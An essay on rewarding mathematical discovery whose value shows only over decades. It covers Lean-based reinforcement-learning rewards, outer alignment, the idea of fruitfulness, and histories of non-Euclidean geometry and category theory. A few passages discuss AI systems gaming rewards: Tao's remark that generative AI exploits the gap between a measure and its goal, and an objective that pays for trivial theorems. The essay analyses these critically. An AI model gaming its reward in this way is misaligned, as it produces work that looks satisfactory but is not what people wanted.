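# Rewarding mathematical discovery when its value takes decades to show

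## Checkable proofs and unmeasured value

Mathematical research produces proofs, along with the definitions, questions and methods that later proofs rest on. Anyone with the right training can check a written proof, and a computer can check one written in a suitable formal language. The value of an idea can take decades to judge, because it depends on what other people do with it. Hiring committees and prize juries have long faced this delay. It is now a harder problem for companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do mathematics, because these systems learn from numerical scores that must be available during training.

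### What mathematicians make

A definition fixes what a word means, as in "A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself." A definition can be more or less useful, but it isn't true or false. A conjecture is a precise statement that people suspect is true but nobody has proved. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, was a conjecture from 1859 until November 2026. The location of those zeros is related to how the primes are distributed along the number line.

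A theorem is a statement with a proof. One of the oldest is that there are infinitely many primes. For any positive whole number n, we can multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to n and add 1. The smallest prime factor of the result must be larger than n, because a prime factor no larger than n would also divide the product, and so would have to divide the 1 left over. Diehl's *The Future of Maths May Be Deeply Weird* includes a version of this argument, about ten lines long, that a computer can check.

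A technique is a method of proof that can establish more than one result. For example, multiplying all the primes up to some limit and adding 1 gives a number that none of those primes divides, which shows that there are infinitely many primes. Using 4 times the same product, minus 1, and extending the argument slightly shows that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

Credit in mathematics goes mostly to theorems, and many mathematicians think this gets the order of importance wrong. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that the most important work is often finding definitions that capture an idea clearly and lead to new work. Bessis, who worked in algebra, describes an example in *The fall of the theorem economy*. The best theorem in one of Bessis's preprints took only a few pages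 to prove once the definitions were right. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the language for it. Bessis never submitted the preprint to a journal, but later used one of its definitions as the key ingredient in solving a well-known conjecture, and that solution made Bessis's reputation. This is one person's account of their own work, but it shows how a definition can go largely unrewarded until it helps prove a major theorem.

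### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, and the most relevant one here is Lean. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof, usually as a series of tactics, short commands that each carry out a piece of reasoning such as an induction or a substitution. A small core program then checks that every resulting step follows the rules of logic. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formalised definitions and theorems, so a new proof can start from existing results, such as the basic theory of prime numbers, instead of from the axioms.

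Large projects often begin with a blueprint, which maps every statement in a proof and how the statements depend on each other. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend worked on single goals from the blueprint for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Nobody has to vouch for volunteers in a project like this, because Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

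The library can also hold a statement that has no proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib when nobody could prove it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched Mathlib's statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several separate checkers then examined the proof itself. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified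 the result within a day. Certification did not require anyone to fully understand the proof, and the Fields medallist James Maynard remarked that no human yet does.

### Why a proof checker makes a good reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by scoring the actions it tries. In each situation, or state, the agent picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's policy as the rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards given less weight. The agent learns only from these rewards and is never shown which action was right.

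Theorem proving in Lean fits this scheme with almost no adjustment. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind. The state lists the facts established so far and the goals still to prove, and an action is a tactic. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, and the attempt ends when the system finds a proof or runs out of time. A five-tactic proof scores −5 and a twelve-tactic proof scores −12, so training favours shorter proofs. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) uses a simpler setup in which the model writes a whole proof and Lean compiles it. The model gets a positive reward if the proof checks and a penalty if a goal remains unsolved or a step makes no sense.

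It is hard to think of a better training signal for correctness than a proof checker such as Lean. Checking a proof takes little compute and no human grader, and the result is the same every time, regardless of the proof's style. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, the Fields medallist Tao (2026) warns that generative AI optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory output and is therefore unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and the thing it measures. A confident wrong step in a long proof can fool a human reader, but a proof checker leaves very little gap between passing the check and being correct.

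However, the verdict shows only that a given statement follows from the axioms. Both of these systems take the statement to be proved as an input, and the reward doesn't depend on whether that statement was worth proving.

### Outer alignment, and a flood of true statements

In AI safety, outer alignment is the problem of writing an objective that matches what people want from a system. Getting the trained system to pursue that objective is a separate problem, called inner alignment. The written objective nearly matches what people want when the goal is correct mathematics, but the two differ even in a very small example when the goal is worthwhile mathematics.

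Suppose a designer gives an agent one point for every new theorem that Lean accepts. If A, B, C and D are theorems, then so are "A and B" and "(A and B) and (C and D)". Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, work out how fast this grows. If each round joins every pair of statements from the round before, then, ignoring small factors, k truths yield k² statements after one round, k⁴ after two, and k raised to the power 2ʲ after j. Ten truths yield about 10³² theorems after five rounds. All of them are correct and a machine could certify any of them, but nobody would want to read them. *What Mathematical Logic Says about the Foundations of Mathematics* (2016) points out that one can also pass from A to "A and A", or to "B implies A" for any B.

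Paying only for theorems that are hard to prove would exclude the conjunctions, but it would still reward some useless results. Barkeshli and colleagues include a similar test in their criteria for an automated discoverer, which should be able to tell whether a theorem is new, in the sense of not being easily provable from what it already knows. A theorem giving the exact number of primes between two thirty-digit numbers picked at random would pass this test because it is laborious to prove, but it would be of no use to anyone. Weatherall and Wolfson distinguish two kinds of correct but uninteresting theorem: trivial ones, from which nobody learns anything, and ones about objects with no real connection to the rest of mathematics. A test of difficulty excludes only the trivial ones.

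Against the objection that every truth is interesting to somebody, Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a proof has value through its part in what mathematicians are trying to do, and that producing sentences a formal system permits was never the aim. If they are right, a proof's worth depends partly on a community and its purposes, so it can't be determined from the formal statement alone. But Barkeshli and colleagues think that part of a theorem's importance may lie in its position in the network of all provable statements, in which case a machine might one day compute that part. Their list also includes independent validation of whatever the agent selects as a discovery, including evaluation by humans. Existing proof checkers therefore cannot certify worth, but this does not show that no machine ever could.

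Tao reaches the same difficulty by trying to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving. "Solve as many open problems as possible" encourages wrong solutions. Adding "and verify them" encourages correct proofs that nobody understands. Adding clear exposition still leaves results that other mathematicians never absorb into their own work. Beyond absorption, Tao wants important results to become part of the definitive theory of their field, restated in their natural generality and with the right proof replacing the first one. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable, and notes that many applications become feasible only after it. Of the five stages in the finished goal, a proof checker can dependably score the first two, finding a proof and verifying it.

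Mathematicians didn't have to spell this out because the stages used to happen together. Solving a famous problem generally took a new idea, so the solution was good evidence of one. Bessis compares a solved conjecture to a cryptographic proof of conceptual innovation, and thinks AI has broken the link between solutions and new ideas. The evidence so far is mixed. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but never put together. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains ideas that are useful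 elsewhere.

### Mathematics in late 2026

Proofs have become plentiful. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with the results fully formulated in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day. In October the company released 706 significant results together, according to Understanding AI, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. AI systems have also produced a complete formal version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, counts among the events that have upset the classic picture of mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that a language model can produce a decent result in under an hour with little or no human help. Tao predicted in August that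 proofs would go from scarce to abundant, and that verified proofs would pile up faster than people could digest them. With hundreds of long-standing problems solved since September, the bottleneck is now deciding which questions to ask and which answers to keep.

So far, money and effort have gone to the part of mathematics that a machine can score. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, complains that companies have spent billions getting language models to prove theorems, orders of magnitude more than on uses such as finding patterns in mathematical data or searching for new objects. Avigad blames the wish to impress investors, but the convenience of the reward probably also contributes. Kasirzadeh similarly contrasts a "checklist" model of progress, in which mathematics advances by settling a list of named problems, with a model in which mathematics is open-ended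 and people keep renegotiating what it is for. The checklist model is much easier to turn into a training objective.

Some mathematicians expect humans to remain responsible for selection. Several mathematicians interviewed in the summer of 2026 for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* thought AI would not be good at theory-building, meaning inventing new definitions and frameworks. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, doubted this, pointing out that people had said the same about contest problems and then about research. The record since then supports his general point. Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematicians will still be needed to formulate and rank questions, but they allow that AI may eventually do this better too.

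This leaves open what such a system would learn from. AlphaProof could improve because Lean checked whether each attempt had succeeded. A system learning to propose good definitions would need comparable feedback on their fruitfulness, roughly how much further mathematics or application they make possible. A training run cannot wait decades for that feedback. Can anything measured soon after a discovery serve as a proxy for value that shows only decades later?

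## What it means for a mathematical idea to be fruitful

Judging a proxy for long-run value requires first defining that value. The fruitfulness of a mathematical idea, whether a definition, conjecture, theorem or technique, is how much further mathematics or application it makes possible. An idea makes a piece of work possible if people can do that work with it, but with their earlier tools could not have done it or could have done it only with far more effort. The further work must also be worth having, because every theorem has an unlimited supply of trivial consequences, and counting those would make all theorems equally fruitful.

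A mathematical idea can be fruitful without being true or difficult, although both merits are easy to mistake for fruitfulness. Euler claimed that 1 + 2 + 3 + ⋯ = −1/12, which is false as ordinary addition because the running total grows without limit. But, as Asvin G. recounts in *The Second Machine Turn* (2025), treating such sums as if they had finite values gave Euler consistent and useful results on several problems, and a theory developed a century later explained why. Stokes' theorem, which relates what happens throughout a region to what happens on its boundary, has important consequences. Yet Michael Spivak, in a textbook that Tappenden quotes in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, calls the theorem trivial because its terms have the right definitions.

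Usefulness outside mathematics counts towards fruitfulness when an idea opens up new applications. A calculation of the load on one bridge is useful, but it may lead to nothing else. A fruitful idea can also go entirely unrecognised. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher, solved a problem of Gauss about which number systems of a certain kind have unique factorisation into primes. Venkatesh's *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* describes how mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, partly because he was an outsider and partly because of imprecisions in the older work behind it. The modern theory of "Heegner points" grew out of the same approach.

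Beauty is the hardest merit to separate from fruitfulness, because many mathematicians use it as a guide to what matters. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy granted that a good chess problem is beautiful, and even that it is genuine mathematics, but thought it unimportant because it lacks "seriousness". Hardy called a theorem serious if the ideas it connects are significant, and an idea significant if it has natural and illuminating links with many other mathematical ideas. His example of a theorem without seriousness is a fact about four-digit numbers that connects to almost nothing. Setting aside palindromes and numbers that end in zero, only 8712 and 9801 are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089).

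Fruitfulness differs slightly from seriousness, because it concerns the work that follows an idea rather than the idea's connections. Hardy expected serious theorems to lead to important advances, and so to be fruitful.

### What "makes possible" means

In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884), the logician Gottlob Frege wrote that a fruitful definition draws new boundaries between things, instead of just recombining boundaries that people had already drawn. He considered a definition unfruitful if leaving it out would create no gap in any proof.

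One can always leave a definition out, since a writer could spell out the meaning of "prime" wherever the word occurs. Boddy points out in *Frege on the Fruitfulness of Definitions* that Frege required definitions to be eliminable in this way and to make nothing new provable. Taken at face value, these requirements seem to rule out fruitful definitions, but Boddy thinks Frege's position is coherent. Schirn sees a conflict between Frege's 1884 claim and his other writings, which treat definitions as abbreviations that simplify proofs without making any new proof possible.

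Mathematicians may need an idea in practice even when their proofs could logically do without it. Fruitfulness concerns this practical need, so measuring it requires considering effort as well as logic. Venkatesh quotes a challenge from the topologist Friedhelm Waldhausen, who invited readers to translate one of his proofs out of its abstract language and then try to explain it to somebody. The translated proof would be just as valid, but hardly anyone could follow it. Effort also limits the search for proofs. Asvin G. considers a proof of 20 steps with 100 options at each step, which gives 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible sequences, far too many to try one by one. A good concept lets the searcher take a few large steps instead.

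### The Legendre symbol

This still leaves the question of which consequences are worth having. Tappenden suggests that a consequence is significant if, among other things, it helps answer a "why" question that mathematicians care about. His main example starts with remainders.

A number is a square modulo an odd prime p if it leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by p. Dividing the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 by 7 leaves remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so the nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4. The nonzero squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, according to tables from the number theory summer school CTNT (2024).

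The law of quadratic reciprocity relates two questions about different odd primes p and q that have no obvious connection, whether p is a square modulo q and whether q is a square modulo p. If both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, the answers are opposite. Otherwise, they are the same. For example, 7 and 11 both leave remainder 3, and 11 is a square modulo 7, since it is equivalent to 4, but 7 is not a square modulo 11.

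The Legendre symbol, written (n/p), equals 1 if n is a nonzero square modulo p, −1 if n is not a square, and 0 if p divides n. With it, the whole law fits into one formula:

(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

For 7 and 11 the exponent is 6 × 10 / 4 = 15, which is odd, so the product is −1 and the answers must differ. For 5 and 11 the exponent is 10, so the answers must agree, and in fact each is a square modulo the other. The symbol also shortens proofs. One of Gauss's proofs treats eight cases, and Dirichlet used a slightly more general symbol to reduce them to two.

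Tappenden argues that whether the Legendre symbol is natural or artificial is itself a mathematical question, which mathematicians answer through later work. One might reasonably suspect that the symbol is only a trick, because the formula is short only when the case distinctions are moved into the symbol's definition. One could likewise produce a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn by inventing a word for anything that is one or the other. Some of the evidence on the question is elementary. The symbol of a product is the product of the symbols. For example, neither 3 nor 5 is a square modulo 7, but their product 15 leaves remainder 1 and is a square, in agreement with (−1) × (−1) = 1. The textbook section *Introducing the Legendre Symbol* quotes a related point, that having a symbol turned the property of being a square into an object that mathematicians could study.

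The stronger evidence took much longer to arrive. Mathematicians looked for similar laws for cubes, fourth powers and higher powers, and had to enlarge the number system to find them. Nearly two centuries after Euler, this work led to the Artin reciprocity law, which is built around a function called the Artin symbol. In the original case of squares, the Artin symbol becomes the Legendre symbol. It is easy to invent a generalisation that contains a given formula, and most are worthless. Mathematicians valued this one because it explained why reciprocity holds and because developing it connected fields that had seemed unrelated.

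Tappenden's other main example shows that two definitions can pick out exactly the same things and still differ in fruitfulness. At school, students learn that a prime is a number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Under another definition, a number p other than 1 is prime if, whenever p divides a product bc, it divides b or c. The two definitions agree for positive whole numbers but differ in the larger system of numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. In that system, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 has only trivial divisors there, so it still fits the school definition. But it divides the product (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either factor, so it fails the other definition. Number theorists now use the definition about products because the most important facts about primes turned out to depend on it. A proof checker working only with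 ordinary whole numbers could confirm that the definitions are equivalent, but that would give no reason to prefer either.

### Realised and expected fruitfulness

Both of Tappenden's verdicts rest on mathematics that came after the definitions he assesses, so a judgment of an idea must state the date at which it is made. In 1976 the philosopher of science Ernan McMullin distinguished proven from untested fertility, a distinction Nolan (1999) sets out in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?* Proven fertility is how well a theory has so far suggested the right changes at the right time and extended to new areas. Untested fertility is the promise it still has.

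McMullin was writing about scientific theories, and wanted to use their proven fertility as evidence that they are roughly true. That argument is contested. Schindler (2016), in *Theoretical Fertility McMullin-style*, concludes that McMullin's preferred example, an early model of the atom, does not support it. Mathematics does not need the argument, since proofs establish truth there. But the distinction in time carries over well:

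- **Realised fruitfulness** is what an idea has in fact made possible up to a given date.
- **Expected fruitfulness** is what one can reasonably predict that an idea will make possible, given what is known at a given date.

A new idea has no realised fruitfulness, but its expected fruitfulness can be high from the first day and can later rise or fall. Nolan compares forward-looking fertility to a lottery ticket, which is valuable because of the prize it might bring. Suppose an idea has one chance in a hundred of opening up a large field, and will otherwise lead nowhere. Ninety-nine out of a hundred such ideas will never have any realised fruitfulness, but it may still have been right to pursue all of them. An idea can also have an excellent record and little left to offer, just as a lottery ticket is not worth keeping after the draw.

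Expected fruitfulness depends on what the available evidence supports, not on what people happen to expect, so a whole field can overestimate or underestimate it. Nolan thinks people can judge it with some accuracy without hindsight, and that researchers have to because they cannot follow every line of inquiry, but does not say how they do it or how well.

### Two definitions in an unsubmitted preprint

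Bessis's April 2026 essay gives a detailed example of how hard this judgement can be. He writes that the real innovation in the preprint he never submitted was the language it introduced, especially Definitions 2.4 and 9.3. They belong to Garside theory, an area of algebra that grew out of the study of braids. Much of the groundwork consisted of replacing the axioms in a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general ones, which Bessis likens to a giant find-and-replace. He never wrote out the hundreds of pages of detail.

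A referee would have seen a modest change to known axioms, a lot of missing routine work, and a main theorem with a short proof, and could easily have written a negative report. The change was valuable because of what people could later do with it, and very little of that was in the preprint.

The evidence that the definitions were fruitful came from other work. Definition 9.3 later helped David Bessis solve a well-known problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. Roughly, the conjecture is that the loops in certain highly symmetric spaces determine the shape of the whole space, up to stretching and bending. A 700-page book on Garside theory also uses the new language and supplies much of the missing groundwork. Bessis values the definitions more than the famous proof, and calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions.

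Bessis is judging his own work two decades later, and the successful proof is presumably part of the reason for his verdict. If the conjecture had not been proved, Definition 9.3 might look much less impressive today. Bessis names only that definition as an ingredient of the proof, so the case for Definition 2.4 rests on the book and on other people's use of the language. But he also remembers a sudden flash of meaning soon after having the idea, and regards it as a sign of long-term value. If he is right, he had evidence of expected fruitfulness that a reader of the preprint did not have.

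### Neglected ideas, rival ideas and different minds

An idea that nobody takes up has zero realised fruitfulness, though its expected fruitfulness may once have been high. Bessis's favourite among his own theorems is an example. He announced it in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, after he had left academia, and never wrote down a proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would develop it, but now thinks that announcing the result removed the incentive to do so. The neglect is therefore better evidence of how mathematicians assign credit than of the theorem's worth. The theorem might have been fruitful if people had used it, but the historical record cannot confirm this. Heegner's proof would have looked just as barren in the 1950s, before mathematicians recognised its value.

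An idea can be fruitful even if a rival would have done the same work, provided nobody had yet found the rival. This is because fruitfulness is judged against the tools people had when the idea appeared. The undiscovered rival may still make a large difference to how much credit the discoverer deserves. If people already had the rival, the new idea made little possible. Definition 9.3 falls between these cases. Bessis invented it himself, then discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction already in the literature of algebraic K-theory, a distant branch of mathematics. It seems fair to count Definition 9.3 as fruitful for Garside theory, because nobody in that field knew about the earlier construction. Such judgements may be needed less often in future, since Bessis suspects that a good language model could have spotted the resemblance early on.

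Even two forms of the same result can differ in fruitfulness. Numerical analysts write a square table of numbers, or matrix, as a product QR of two special matrices. Pure mathematicians learn an equivalent theorem in geometric language. Venkatesh describes a procedure that multiplies the factors in the opposite order, as RQ, then factors the result and repeats. The numbers on the diagonal usually converge to the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches space. This is a basic method of scientific computing. Swapping the factors makes little sense in the geometric language, and pure mathematicians did not discover the method.

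Venkatesh gives good reasons to think that an idea's fruitfulness depends on the minds that use it. AlphaProof solved a competition problem about the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a. Venkatesh solved it by working modulo one prime at a time, as number theorists habitually do. AlphaProof worked directly modulo ab + 1, which is usually not prime. The two arguments are closely related, but working modulo a prime suits people because most of school algebra still applies, including division. Modulo 6, by contrast, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 leave the same remainder, so one cannot safely divide by 2. A system with different limits on memory and time has no particular reason to favour primes.

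A more extreme case is a definition of a group, one of the basic structures of algebra, that uses a single equation instead of the usual several axioms. A theorem-proving program called OTTER helped prove that the equation suffices, but the proof's lines, about thirty in all, are nearly impossible for a person to follow. Venkatesh could never use this definition in teaching. Machines can also make an existing human concept less fruitful. Venkatesh once built an elaborate theory to determine whether a single number was positive or negative, and would not have bothered if a machine could have done the calculation.

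Asvin G. argues that any reasoner, human or artificial, faces the same explosion of possible proofs and needs concepts to get through it. The argument shows that machines will need some concepts, but not necessarily the ones people use, so it is compatible with Venkatesh's point. A concept could well be fruitful for machines and not for people, so a claim about fruitfulness should name the users as well as the date. The users' abilities determine what an idea makes possible. Whether the resulting mathematics is worth having is a separate question that depends on whose purposes it is meant to serve.

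### Is fruitfulness just popularity?

A sceptic could say that this account only describes fashion. Ideas that attract many researchers lead to a lot of further work, and people then call them fruitful. Nolan takes a version of this worry from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that scientists may prefer theories with many open problems simply because these give them something to do. Fruitfulness would then be a practical attraction, like the prospect of funding.

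Nolan replies that a fertile theory has the potential to improve, not merely to change or keep people busy. In mathematics, the equivalent test is whether later work achieves something people had reason to want independently of the idea. Definition 9.3 helped prove a conjecture that was already a classical problem. The theory that grew out of quadratic reciprocity explained a coincidence that had puzzled mathematicians since before the Legendre symbol existed. A field whose results only answer questions about its own definitions has not passed this test, however many people work in it.

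In practice, too, popularity and fruitfulness do not always go together. Heegner's proof had almost no following for years. Hilbert's 1899 book on the axioms of geometry, by contrast, set off a fashion in the United States for finding alternative axioms for familiar structures. Between 1902 and 1905 mathematicians published definitions of a group with three, four and five axioms, and the wider programme attracted prominent mathematicians such as Oswald Veblen and Norbert Wiener. According to Venkatesh, it had faded by about 1930. It is not a clear example of popularity without fruitfulness, however, because interest in the same questions revived with electronic computers, to which they were better suited.

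The sceptic is right that mathematicians' tastes affect judgements of fruitfulness, because somebody has to decide which later results are worth having, and mathematicians usually decide this together. But while taste may lead them to study general reciprocity laws, it doesn't determine whether the Legendre symbol turns up in those laws. The sceptic's objection is much stronger against attempts to measure fruitfulness, because the easiest things to count, such as citations, are records of attention.

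## How long the value of mathematical ideas has taken to show

The value of some mathematical ideas became clear within five years of publication, while that of others took more than fifty. Sometimes the delay was long because nobody could have predicted what an idea would lead to, and sometimes because few people had read the evidence that already existed. One can often tell these cases apart by asking what a well-informed judge could have seen at each date.

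### Non-Euclidean geometry

Euclid's parallel postulate amounts to the claim that, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the original line. Mathematicians spent about two thousand years trying to derive this from Euclid's other axioms. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky, in Kazan, and János Bolyai, a Hungarian army officer, independently developed a geometry in which many lines through the point never meet the original line. In this "hyperbolic" geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and the shortfall is proportional to the triangle's area.

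Lobachevsky published his hyperbolic geometry in Russian, in a Kazan University journal, in 1829 and 1830. Bolyai's account appeared in 1832 as an appendix to his father's Latin textbook. Both works contained many theorems, including a full trigonometry, and no contradiction, but neither author could prove that a contradiction would never arise. Lobachevsky looked to astronomy for evidence that physical space is hyperbolic, and found that if the angles of a triangle added up to less than 180 degrees, the difference was too small to measure. By 1836 he had found one modest use for the geometry, in calculating integrals.

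Informed opinion was divided. In 1832 Mikhail Ostrogradsky, a leading Russian mathematician, reported to the St Petersburg Academy of Sciences that Lobachevsky's work did not deserve its attention. The same year Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had privately reached similar conclusions, wrote to his friend Gerling that Bolyai was a genius of the first rank. Gauss was the best-placed judge in Europe and saw the quality of the work almost at once, but he did little to tell anyone else. He had told the astronomer Bessel in 1829 that he was keeping his own results back because he feared an outcry.

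Bernhard Riemann made the next advance in a lecture at Göttingen in 1854. In the ordinary plane, Pythagoras's theorem gives the length ds of a small step as ds² = dx² + dy². Gauss had already studied curved surfaces by letting the coefficients in such a formula vary from point to point. Riemann extended this to spaces of any number of dimensions and showed how the coefficients determine the curvature at each point. Euclid's geometry has zero curvature everywhere. Hyperbolic geometry has the same negative curvature everywhere, and can be described by the upper half of the plane with ds² = (dx² + dy²)/y². In most of Riemann's geometries, the curvature changes from place to place.

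A mathematician in the audience could have seen that the scheme was very general and that it made the geometry of physical space an open question. Riemann himself suggested that the answer might depend on forces acting in space. These were fair grounds for expecting the scheme to be very fruitful. But hardly anyone outside the room could judge it until the lecture was published in 1868, two years after Riemann's death, so late publication accounts for fourteen years of the famous delay.

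Also in 1868, Eugenio Beltrami supplied the evidence of consistency that Lobachevsky and Bolyai had lacked. In one of his models, the "points" of the hyperbolic plane are the points inside an ordinary disc, and the "lines" are straight chords of the disc. Distances stretch towards the edge, so that the edge is infinitely far away. Given a chord and a point off it, many chords through the point miss the first, so the parallel postulate fails. Every theorem of hyperbolic geometry becomes a statement about an ordinary disc. A contradiction in the new geometry would therefore be a contradiction in Euclid's too, so a judge could now be as confident that the new geometry was consistent as that Euclid's was.

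Interest had begun to grow a few years earlier. Gauss died in 1855, and his letters, published in the early 1860s, revealed how highly he had thought of the work. Jules Hoüel's French translation of Lobachevsky followed in 1866. The interest owed more to Gauss's reputation than to any new evidence about the geometry.

Hyperbolic geometry proved fruitful in the early 1880s, about fifty years after Lobachevsky and Bolyai's work on it, when Henri Poincaré found that its symmetries were the key to a new class of functions he was studying. A century later it had become central to the study of three-dimensional spaces, largely through William Thurston's work.

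General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, is a poor example of the value of hyperbolic geometry, although popular accounts often use it as one. Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of four-dimensional spacetime, which varies with the matter and energy present, whereas the hyperbolic plane has two dimensions and constant curvature. He needed Riemann's broader geometry, extended in a way Riemann had not considered so that ds² can be negative. He also needed methods of calculation that Christoffel, Ricci and Levi-Civita developed between 1869 and 1901, and that Marcel Grossmann showed him in 1912. Riemann's lecture built on Gauss's theory of surfaces and does not mention Lobachevsky or Bolyai, so the connection between them and Einstein is indirect, and how to divide the credit is a separate question.

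Nobody in 1854 could have predicted general relativity, because it depended on physics that did not yet exist. A judge might still have predicted that Riemann's idea would matter a great deal, without being able to say for what.

### Category theory

The history of category theory is easier to trace by date, because its inventors wrote down what they expected of it. A category consists of objects and mappings between them, with a rule for chaining the mappings, so that a mapping from A to B followed by one from B to C gives a mapping from A to C. Sets and functions form a category, and so do topological spaces and continuous functions. A functor translates one category into another and preserves the chaining. A natural transformation is a systematic way to pass from one functor to another, compatible with all the mappings involved.

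Samuel Eilenberg, a topologist, and Saunders Mac Lane, an algebraist, began working together after Eilenberg noticed that one of Mac Lane's calculations in algebra gave the same answer as a calculation in topology. To explain such coincidences, they needed a precise notion of "natural". Topologists had several methods for computing the homology groups of a space, which describe its holes algebraically. As *A Prehistory of n-Categorical Physics* (2009) explains, Eilenberg and Mac Lane wanted to express that these methods agree systematically, and do not merely happen to give matching groups for each space. According to Marquis's *What is Category Theory?* (2006), they created functors to define natural transformations, and categories to define functors.

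Eilenberg and Mac Lane (1945) set out category theory in *General Theory of Natural Equivalences*, a 64-page paper whose value as a clear language was evident at the time. But they called the category concept "essentially an auxiliary one" and remarked that one could drop it altogether. Eilenberg thought that no further paper on the subject would be needed. They had more ambition for their suggestion that the theory continued Felix Klein's programme of classifying geometries by their symmetries. They underestimated the category concept, which grew into a field, and overestimated their original plan for continuing Klein's programme, which according to Marquis was a dead end.

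Stories of hostility to the paper are better evidence of what its authors feared than of what happened. Mac Lane later called the paper a "far out" endeavour that might never have been published, in a passage that Roberts (2019) discusses on a mailing list for category theorists. He also recalled that Eilenberg, who knew the journal's editor, had suggested a young referee with a taste for abstraction. The editors received the manuscript on 15 May 1945, according to nLab's *General Theory of Natural Equivalences*, and printed it that September. Marquis traces the phrase "general abstract nonsense", which many people take for an insult, to the topologist Norman Steenrod, who took categories seriously from early on because they helped him solve a problem of his own.

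That problem was to find axioms for homology. Eilenberg and Steenrod announced their axioms in 1945 and published an influential book on them in 1952, in which a homology theory is a functor satisfying certain conditions. Category theory was therefore fruitful for its stated purpose within a few years. Yet by the early 1950s Bourbaki, a group of very capable, mostly French mathematicians who were rewriting the foundations of mathematics, had decided not to use the language of categories. *The history of the General Adjoint Functor Theorem* (2023) calls it regrettable that, as a consequence, a result by Pierre Samuel lost its categorical flavour when Bourbaki took it up. The decision may have been reasonable at the time, since Marquis argues that for roughly its first fifteen years category theory was a helpful language and not yet a theory.

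Two developments changed this. In 1957 Alexander Grothendieck showed that the methods of homological algebra work in any category with certain properties, so tools made for one kind of object could be used for many others. He and his school then used this approach to rebuild algebraic geometry. In 1958 Daniel Kan published the notion of adjoint functors. Two functors F and G are adjoint if mappings from F(X) to Y correspond naturally to mappings from X to G(Y). For example, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number corresponds to a function that takes the first input and returns a function of the second.

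Eilenberg and Mac Lane had known an algebraic version of that example since 1942 and included it in their 1945 paper. Mac Lane often wondered why they had missed the general concept. Marquis does not find it surprising, because they were studying how natural isomorphisms unify different results, not the properties of functors. Still, the most important concept in the later theory was implicit in a printed example for more than a decade, and the two mathematicians who knew the example best did not notice it.

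During the 1960s William Lawvere proposed categories as a foundation for all of mathematics. Mac Lane wrote in the proceedings of a 1968 conference that category theory had become a flourishing specialty in the previous six or eight years. Roberts takes this to mean that it began to flourish around 1960 to 1962, some sixteen years after the founding paper. Mac Lane eventually called Eilenberg's belief that one paper would be enough "wildly wrong".

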